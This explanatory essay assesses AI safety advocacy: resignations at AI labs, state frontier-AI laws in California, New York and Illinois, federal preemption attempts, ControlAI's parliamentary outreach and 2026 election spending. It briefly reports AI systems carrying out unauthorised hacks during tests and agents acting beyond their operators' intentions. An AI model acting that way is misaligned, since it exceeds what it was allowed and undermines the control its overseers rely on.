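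Coxon's resignation has no success condition, because he did not ask a named person to do a specific thing. Just after he resigned, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. That is a real concession, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* suggests that staff should now hold the companies to a date for it.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at the start of October. He thinks AI companies should operate like nuclear power plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted cultural change even more than new rules, but outsiders would find that change hard to check.

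### Do the most cautious leave, and do companies replace them?

One objection to lc's proposal is that the most worried researchers would be the ones to leave, and the resignations reported so far partly support it. Saunders, Sharma, Turner and Robinson all worked on making AI safer, and their leaving did little to slow the development of new capabilities. Coxon is the clearest exception, because he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. These cases may be unrepresentative, since journalists are more likely to notice a safety researcher who leaves with a warning than an engineer who leaves quietly.

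An invented example separates the two parts of the objection. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 200 are seriously worried about extinction, and 50 of those resign. If the company replaces nobody, 150 of the remaining 950 are worried, or 15.8 per cent instead of 20. If it replaces all 50 from a pool in which 5 per cent are worried, the share is almost the same:

(150 + 50 × 0.05) ÷ 1,000 = 15.25%

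The company becomes less cautious whether or not it replaces the researchers it loses. Having 5 per cent fewer researchers could delay its work, but if it replaces them there may be no delay.

The example leaves out the effect of resignations on the researchers who stay. If the resignations persuaded about one in eighteen of the unworried researchers, the share who are worried would return to 20 per cent. Hubinger's reply to Coxon shows that a resignation can lead colleagues to speak up, although he was already worried. Most worried staff have stayed so far, judging by the more than 1,300 who signed the July letter.

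Companies rarely disclose who took over a person's work, so there is little direct evidence about how easily they can replace researchers who leave. Astral Codex Ten argues that the best researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are almost irreplaceable, especially if dozens leave together. High pay supports this for the researchers whom companies compete hardest to hire. Companies may not miss their safety researchers as much, and OpenAI dismissed three of them.

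In the discussion of lc's post *a strategy like "get existing top AGI researchers to stop"*, one reader feared that if DeepMind's researchers quit, less careful ones at Meta would build AGI instead. lc answered that nobody would ask Iranian nuclear scientists to stay in their jobs as a check on more radical colleagues. But lc did not want people genuinely working on alignment to leave, and thought that someone who became worried but stayed could also be useful.

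Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, took up the replacement objection again in autumn 2026. He opposed SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), a strategy in which employees would quit and then warn the public. He wanted to keep open a different plan, in which the more careful companies build powerful AI first and use their lead to make it safer. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's plan amounts to the same race that less thoughtful people recommend, since every company can believe it is the good one. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

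The disagreement depends mainly on what a worried employee can achieve by staying. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) credits leading researchers with reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic from within. Alexander wants employees to organise. In the United States, this takes only two employees acting together over their working conditions, and the law would protect them from dismissal for doing so, though not for striking over matters unrelated to their work.

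Organised employees could also make agreements across companies. In one of Alexander's examples, OpenAI's managers want a new model design that is harder to monitor, and say that Anthropic will build it if they don't. OpenAI's researchers could refuse if Anthropic's researchers promised to strike over the same design. Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build it, and Alexander concedes that such a deal might be borderline legal. He also thinks researchers should act soon, because AI may begin to replace them as early as 2027. No group of employees at a frontier developer has yet gone on strike to test this kind of bargaining.

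### Disclosure or delay?

Companies have granted demands for openness more readily than demands to give up work. The costs help to explain why.

| Demand | Result | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Release former staff from OpenAI's exit terms | Granted in about a week | More public criticism |
| Publish safety reports (Google) or a framework (xAI) | Granted late or in part | Staff time, and evidence for critics |
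| Keep OpenAI under non-profit control | Granted in part | Less power for investors |
| End Google's work on Maven and ban weapons work | Mostly granted in 2018, reversed in 2025 | Defence contracts |
| Stop police use of face recognition | Largely granted in 2020 | Sales of a minor product |
| Refuse classified military work at Google, 2026 | Refused | Defence contracts, probably to rivals |
| Pause training for six months, 2023 | Refused | A possible loss of position in the industry |

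Giving up Maven cost Google little. Press reports put the contract at $15 million or less, with hopes inside the company that it might grow to $250 million a year. Even the larger sum was about 0.2 per cent of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was $137 billion. The pledge became more expensive in October 2018, when Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles.

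A frontier developer that stops training gives up progress on its main product. Anthropic had promised to halt development if it could not control the risks, but removed the promise in February 2026. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’*, the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry. Campaigners can't answer this with better publicity, as they could with the exit agreements, because the objection is about what competitors would do.

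No developer is known to have stopped training because of an open letter or a hunger strike. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 after AI systems carried out unauthorised hacks during tests. It resumed under tighter controls, so the incidents explain the pause better than any campaign does. After Coxon's resignation, some company leaders signalled that they might slow down, especially if their rivals did the same, but no single company can make its rivals slow down.

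## What have campaigns aimed at lawmakers achieved?

A law binds a developer's rivals too, which weakens the objection that they will overtake whoever slows down first. Laws also suit targeted campaigns because a bill puts the demand in writing, legislators vote on it in public, and a US state governor usually has a fixed deadline to sign or veto it. Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI, so the clearest results so far come from the states.

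### California's veto and the law that followed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, which in California means that these advocacy groups helped write it and campaigned for it. The bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to assess each model and determine that it posed no unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Governor Signs AI Governance Measures into Law* (2024). They would also have needed a way to shut the model down, and a new state board would have overseen them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argues in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that it mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and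 follow it.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and several large investors opposed the bill. It still passed the Assembly by 48 to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the article on Kris Yotam's wiki. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The Assembly vote was six short of the two thirds needed to override him, and California's legislature had not overridden a governor for more than forty years.

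In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom warned that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", The Hill reported. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill might hold back innovation. The bill's focus on the largest models was probably not his main objection, because a year later he signed a law that also concentrates on the largest models and companies. The duties in SB 1047, and the industry's campaign against them, probably mattered more. But nobody outside the governor's office can say how much of the veto was due to lobbying and how much to his own doubts.

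When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed the bill. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on its recommendations. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls SB 53 a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto.

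SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It also calls for a public computing cluster, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Edwards (2025) points out in *California's newly signed AI law just gave Big Tech exactly what it wanted* that the law does not require developers to test their models for safety and that its enforcement is weaker. The table compares the two Californian bills with the later laws in New York and Illinois.

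| | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | RAISE Act, New York (as amended 2026) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
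| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of computing used in training, 30% for repeats | $1 million | $1 million, $3 million for repeats | $1 million, $3 million for repeats |

In SB 53, California kept the disclosure duties from SB 1047 and dropped those that could have stopped a release. Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $100 million on computing could have faced a $10 million fine for a first violation that caused harm. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation.

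The defeat of SB 1047 seems to have helped the second bill, SB 53. In their press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the sponsors credited the first bill with bringing AI safety to the forefront of a national movement and promised further legislation. They had an obvious motive to say this after losing, but the public record of what followed is better evidence. Newsom answered the veto's critics by appointing experts, the experts recommended transparency, and Wiener wrote a bill that the governor could hardly reject without going against his own advisers.

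The defeat also helped weaken the law, since Wiener followed advice from a group the governor had chosen. If he had asked only for disclosure in 2024, he might have won the same law a year earlier. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the industry's biggest names spent millions on a last-minute campaign against even the milder bill, although Anthropic endorsed it.

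### New York's governor rewrites the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025. Their version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

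In most states the governor can only accept or reject such a bill. New York's governor can also offer to sign it if legislators promise to amend it afterwards. No rule forces them to keep the promise, but according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025), no legislature has broken one. Governor Kathy Hochul had used this power on about one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any governor before her. It was therefore too early to count the June vote as a victory.

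In December, Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if the legislators refused. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a compromise that adopted much of the Californian text but kept several of the legislators' provisions, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The state's Department of Financial Services also gained broad powers to make and enforce rules.

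Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, and the Senate approved the promised amendments by 58 to 1 the next month, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The amendments take effect on 1 January 2027. The campaign won if its victory condition was a signed frontier safety law, but not if it was a ban on releasing dangerous models.

Hochul explained the changes by saying that the original bill imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes them to pressure from the technology industry. The two explanations are compatible, since a governor who gives way to pressure will look for a reason she can defend in public.

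California's SB 53, which Newsom had presented as a blueprint for other states, made it easier for Hochul to cut down New York's bill while still claiming to lead on safety. So the Californian win probably made New York more likely to pass a law, but less likely to pass a stronger one.

### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois modelled its law on the Californian and New York ones but made it stronger. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the earlier laws does. New York's legislators had at first passed a similar requirement, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

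The audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports. Large developers must also let employees report dangers anonymously and send those who do monthly updates on what has been done. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains.

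The Illinois bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI passed 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to the website anintent, which cites NBC News. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill, though trade groups objected to its liability rules, audit standards and possible effects on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI*.

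The companies' support makes it harder to tell what the campaigners contributed. By then, large developers already had to publish safety frameworks in California, so the extra cost was mostly the auditor's fee. The companies may also have wanted large states to follow a similar approach while Congress was undecided. Dougherty (2026) reported at the signing that Illinois lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

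The auditors check whether a developer has followed its own framework, so a company that promises little and does it should pass. Even so, the audit requirement is one of the main provisions that California lost with SB 1047, and it returned in another state less than two years later. The delay in practice is longer, because SB 1047's audits would have begun in 2026.

### The attempt to bar state laws

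These laws would be of little use if Congress stopped states from regulating AI. This is called preemption, meaning that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Opponents had a simple demand, that the Senate remove the moratorium.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The contest was harder than that margin makes it look. The day before, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee still backed a compromise that would have kept a five-year version. She then abandoned it and led the move to strike the whole clause. Once it was clear that the moratorium would fail, even its main champion, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it, so the 99 votes included people who wanted to try again.

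AI safety groups can claim only part of the credit for the moratorium's defeat. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed it and wanted to keep their own powers. Child safety groups and musicians also had state laws to protect. Blackburn's state had passed a law against AI imitations of singers' voices, and that law may have influenced her more than any argument about extinction.

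Republicans tried again within five months. In November, they were circulating language to block state laws, according to Quinlan (2025) in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out.

President Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes later moves, including a White House framework in March 2026 and a proposed Federal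 Trade Commission statement in July that some state AI laws were already preempted.

Pressure of this kind can work without a vote in Congress. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. Before any judge ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on notices to the public. EPIC said the change removed important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits were not the only cause, since Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

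A more moderate proposal followed in the House in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported one safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The version they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

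After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, Trahan announced that the bill would instead set a federal minimum and let states keep any law with stronger protections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. At the start of December she had not released the full text, and no federal statute barred state AI laws.

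### Why defensive wins don't last

The Senate's July 2025 vote to remove the moratorium was about as clear as a campaign result can be, since the clause and the vote count were both public. The counterfactual is also easier to describe than usual, because the moratorium's text set out what would have happened if it had passed. Evaluators would still have to work out who caused its removal.

Defenders of existing policy usually have the advantage in American politics, but Baumgartner and colleagues found that they lose much of it when the White House wants change. By that standard, the defenders of state AI laws did well to hold out from July 2025 to December 2026 against an administration that tried several ways to defeat them.

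But they have to win every time, and their opponents only once. Suppose each serious attempt at preemption has a one in five chance of success. The chance that five attempts in a row all fail is:

0.80⁵ ≈ 0.33

Even with an 80 per cent chance of winning each of the five contests, the defenders would probably lose at least one. The real attempts are not independent, since a heavy defeat may discourage another attempt and an election may change the odds. If preemption passed, today's defenders would be the ones seeking change, and inaction in Congress would work against them.

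A defensive campaign therefore needs a victory condition with an end date, such as "No federal law bars state AI safety laws before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027", rather than one like "State laws are safe", which can't be won or lost. The win is also worth more if campaigners use the time it gives them. California signed SB 53 less than three months after the Senate vote, and New York and Illinois followed within about a year of the vote. A ten-year moratorium would probably have prevented all three laws.

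### ControlAI and the British Parliament

In the United Kingdom, ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, requested individual meetings with members of Parliament (MPs) and members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. Its staff explained the risk of human extinction and asked each politician to sign a short statement. The statement says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The governing Labour Party had promised such regulation.

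lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that by 5 May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and collected 125 signatures. About three full-time staff, who started without contacts in Parliament, did most of this work. Nearly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters went on to sign. ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes steady growth from about 10 supporters to between 40 and 50, after which existing supporters made introductions and each new signature took less effort.

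Emails from the public did much less. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature.

The same comparison ranks ControlAI among the fastest of nine British campaigns. It discloses a conflict of interest, since it was written by members of a community that ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. Some of its choices also make ControlAI look faster. It includes all 125 signatories, although 32 of them sit in devolved legislatures and cannot vote on a bill at Westminster. It also counts from December 2024, while ControlAI dates its first briefings to September or November. Without the devolved members, and counting from September, the rate falls from about 94 supporters a year to about 56. That is still faster than Zero Hour, a climate campaign that won over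 about 45 parliamentarians a year.

Zero Hour had 246 supporters, nearly twice as many as ControlAI, but did not get its Climate and Nature Bill into law, so having many supporters does not guarantee legislation. Friends of the Earth had more success with its Big Ask campaign, which began in 2005. It persuaded 412 MPs, nearly two thirds of the House of Commons, to sign a parliamentary motion for a climate law, and the government put a bill in its programme within 18 months. By comparison, roughly 46 of the 650 MPs supported ControlAI.

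The larger problem is that backbenchers do not decide which bills pass, so most of ControlAI's supporters could not grant its demand. The government controls most of Parliament's time for making law, so ControlAI mainly needs to persuade ministers. Using official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and the figures don't show what anyone said.

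ControlAI's supporters then began asking for specific laws. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment, drafted with the group's input, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. A member of the House of Lords proposed a similar power in September. The government rejected the idea, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). It said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere.

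On 8 September Sobel also introduced a bill, written by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities in charge, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). This definition avoids an argument about intelligence, but someone still has to decide when a system has that ability. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek an international agreement (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

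The government refused to back the bill. The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was set for 13 November. But bills from individual MPs very rarely become law because Parliament gives them little time, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

The campaigners did better on their second request. On 30 November Burnham called for international agreement that humans must stay in control of AI, and promised to put it at the top of the G20 agenda. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also announces a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. But the agreement he described is not a ban on superintelligence, and he asked companies only to be open about their risks. Burnham had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and received a warning from the government's AI Security Institute. The institute's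 advice may well have influenced him more than the letter did.

By the start of December, the campaign had not produced a binding law. Twelve days before Burnham's statement, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still asking for one in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Its proposal goes further than ControlAI's original statement. It includes a new regulator that could pause dangerous training and block a model's release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The proposal is a sign of growing support in Parliament. ControlAI may have encouraged that support, but the summer's accidents with AI agents could also explain it.

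*What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, by a member of ControlAI's staff, describes the campaign's original aim as building common knowledge of the danger among politicians. The number of supporters measures that fairly well, but it would be a poor measure of progress towards a law, because a politician can sign the statement and never vote for a bill.

### What opponents argue, and where lawmakers agreed

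Opponents of these laws argue that they would hurt small developers. Lawyers, reports and audits cost nearly as much for a company with twenty employees as for one with two thousand, so rules written for large companies can protect them from competition. Opponents also worry about open models, which anyone can download and change. A developer that might be liable for what strangers do with its model may stop releasing models, which would hurt the small companies and universities that build on them.

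Lawmakers largely accepted the argument about cost. California, New York and Illinois all place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. SB 1047 had already exempted models that were cheap to train, but its critics did not think this protected people who build on larger ones. The revenue limit addresses that complaint, but it also means a smaller company could train a dangerous model and escape the strictest rules. Newsom objected to a similar gap when he vetoed SB 1047.

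Another objection is that the harms are speculative. No AI system had caused a mass-casualty disaster when legislators debated SB 1047, so nobody could show which safeguards would prevent one. Regulation would impose costs immediately, while its benefits depended on forecasts that experts dispute. A developer also can't prove that its model will never help someone cause a catastrophe. On this view, governments should punish harmful uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone until there is better evidence.

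In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do. SB 53 fits this view because it makes companies disclose information that could support stricter rules later. The objection that loss of control is hypothetical has since become weaker. Narayan (2026) told the British Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that AI agents had acted beyond their operators' intentions in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute. However, none of these incidents resembled the disasters that the laws are meant to prevent.

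The most influential argument in Washington has been that state laws create a patchwork of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, says companies need one standard across all 50 states. He gives the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do it. He also fears that small businesses will leave states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

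His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that federal preemption would save the US government about $600 billion by 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's assumption that preemption would speed up AI adoption. Most state AI bills don't address catastrophic risk. The three frontier laws share much of their text and mainly burden a few very large companies that can afford to follow the strictest version of each rule.

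Hochul accepted the patchwork argument in part when she based New York's law on California's. Connecticut's governor was not persuaded, and in 2026 he signed a broad AI law that the association had asked him to veto. In Congress, the dispute has moved from whether to have a national standard to whether states may go beyond it. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but opposes the three-year ban on state rules, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Trahan's minimum standard would satisfy much of what Butler and Fiefia want, but companies would still face different rules in stricter states.

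## What do the 2026 US elections show?

Campaigners who can't persuade lawmakers can try to replace them in elections. An election has a clear victory condition, because one candidate wins on a known date and officials publish the count. In 2026, groups on both sides of the dispute over AI regulation spent tens of millions of dollars on races for Congress. It is much harder to tell what the money achieved than to find out who won.

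### Who spent the money?

Most of the money went through super PACs, which are political action committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate directly with candidates (The Intercept, 2026). They can't give money to candidates, so they mostly pay for their own advertisements supporting or opposing them.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among its biggest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It works through Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans.

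Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First, according to *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025). The network includes a non-profit, Public First Action, and several super PACs. Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic prohibited anyone from spending its money on elections. However, a gift for other work can still free other donors' money for advertisements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also personally gave $1 million.

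By 20 October, Leading the Future's network had reported spending about $26 million on primaries and $8 million on the general election. Groups that want stronger safeguards had spent $32.1 million and $6.9 million respectively. These figures are from CNBC's count of federal filings, summarised in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives higher totals of at least $54 million for Leading the Future and, by Public First's own count, more than $63 million for Public First. Late spending and state races probably explain some of the difference.

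### Alex Bores's primary

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary on 23 June for New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. Groups that favour AI safety spent more than $19 million supporting him, most of it from Public First's network. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, with 35 per cent of the vote to Lasher's 39 per cent.

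Leading the Future therefore met its victory condition, but Bores would probably have lost anyway. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him, more than Leading the Future spent against Bores. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Bores had a 10 per cent chance of winning on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025. If that was right, the campaign against him could have lowered his chance by at most 10 percentage points.

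Bores's chance of winning rose to 31 per cent by the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national press coverage and helped attract the money that supported him. They may have helped him on balance, although he might have gained support simply by campaigning well.

The effect of his supporters' $19 million is equally hard to judge. An independent poll in April had Bores nine points behind, and he lost by four. Polling error alone could account for much of that change. Public First failed to win him the seat, but the result doesn't show whether its advertisements were useless or brought him close to winning.

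### The races of 3 November

Both networks spent much less on the general election. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The table shows some of the largest sums they spent in contested districts and states, including money from earlier primaries. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The table also includes two smaller groups: Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, and Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group.

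| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), by Leading the Future's network and a closely linked super PAC | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican), by Alliance for a Better Future | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican), by Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
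| Florida, 25th district | $310,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat), by Leading the Future; about $1.6 million to help Scott Singer (Republican), by a super PAC for stricter rules | Moskowitz won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), by Public First | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), by Leading the Future; $612,000 against her, by Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
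| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), by Public First | Evans lost |
| Montana, 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican), by Leading the Future | Flint lost |

All eight Republicans in the table lost, including some whom Leading the Future supported and some whom Public First supported. In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, most of the Republicans supported by either side also lost. The national swing to the Democrats explains these losses better than anyone's position on AI. The Straits Times' *US midterms* attributes the swing to the usual midterm losses of a president's party, and to anger over the cost of living and the war in Iran.

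Leading the Future's worst defeat was in South Carolina, where Graham lost a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Her opponents also used the group's money against her. According to Financial Express' *Why Pro-AI groups poured $29 Million into US midterms*, a Democratic group ran an advertisement saying that data centres were "bankrolling her campaign". The winner, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Nobody has shown how many votes these attacks lost Graham, and she might have been defeated without them, since Democrats also won Senate races in Texas and Kansas that night.

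Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety bills, and Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's AI law, both won seats in the House with Public First's help.

### Why win rates mislead

According to NDTV Profit, 41 (85 per cent) of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported won, with two races still undecided. Of the 17 candidates Public First supported, 10 (59 per cent) won. This gap overstates Leading the Future's relative effectiveness, because it supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it.

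An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and 8 who each have a 50 per cent chance. If its money has no effect at all, the expected number of wins is:

(40 × 0.95) + (8 × 0.50) = 42

The group could advertise a win rate of about 88 per cent without having changed any result. A group that supported 17 candidates in even contests would average only 8.5 wins by chance, so 10 would be slightly better than chance. Evaluators should compare a group's wins with the number that forecasters expected before it announced its support. They should also allow for the national swing, which can make a group that mostly supports one party seem much more or less effective than it was.

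Groups have good reasons to choose likely winners. A winner may be grateful for help that wasn't needed, and a high win rate impresses donors and frightens opponents. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* reports that Leading the Future, which had already claimed victories in four other states, backed Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both front-runners whom Trump had endorsed. The cryptocurrency industry did much the same in 2024, when 82 per cent of the candidates endorsed by the advocacy group Stand With Crypto already had at least a 75 per cent chance of winning, according to White.

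A win rate also gives a small purchase of advertising in a safe seat the same weight as $4.8 million in South Carolina. White's *Election results*, which tracks AI and cryptocurrency money together, shows that the super PACs got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 per cent, but spent 28 per cent of their money on the losing side. In the general election, they lost nine of the first twelve competitive races that news organisations called. Most of the money lost was for cryptocurrency, including $64 million spent in Ohio, so these results are weaker evidence about the AI groups alone.

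### How far does outside spending change votes?

Candidates who are likely to win attract more money, so simply comparing spending with results exaggerates the effect of money. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994), the economist Steven Levitt reduced this problem by studying House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. Because the candidates' own appeal changed little between races, he could examine how changes in their spending affected the vote. He found an extremely small effect.

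Experiments on voters also suggest that campaigns have little effect on which candidate people choose in general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Most tested direct contact, such as letters, calls and home visits. Their best estimate of the effect was zero. Campaigns had more effect in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't decide by party.

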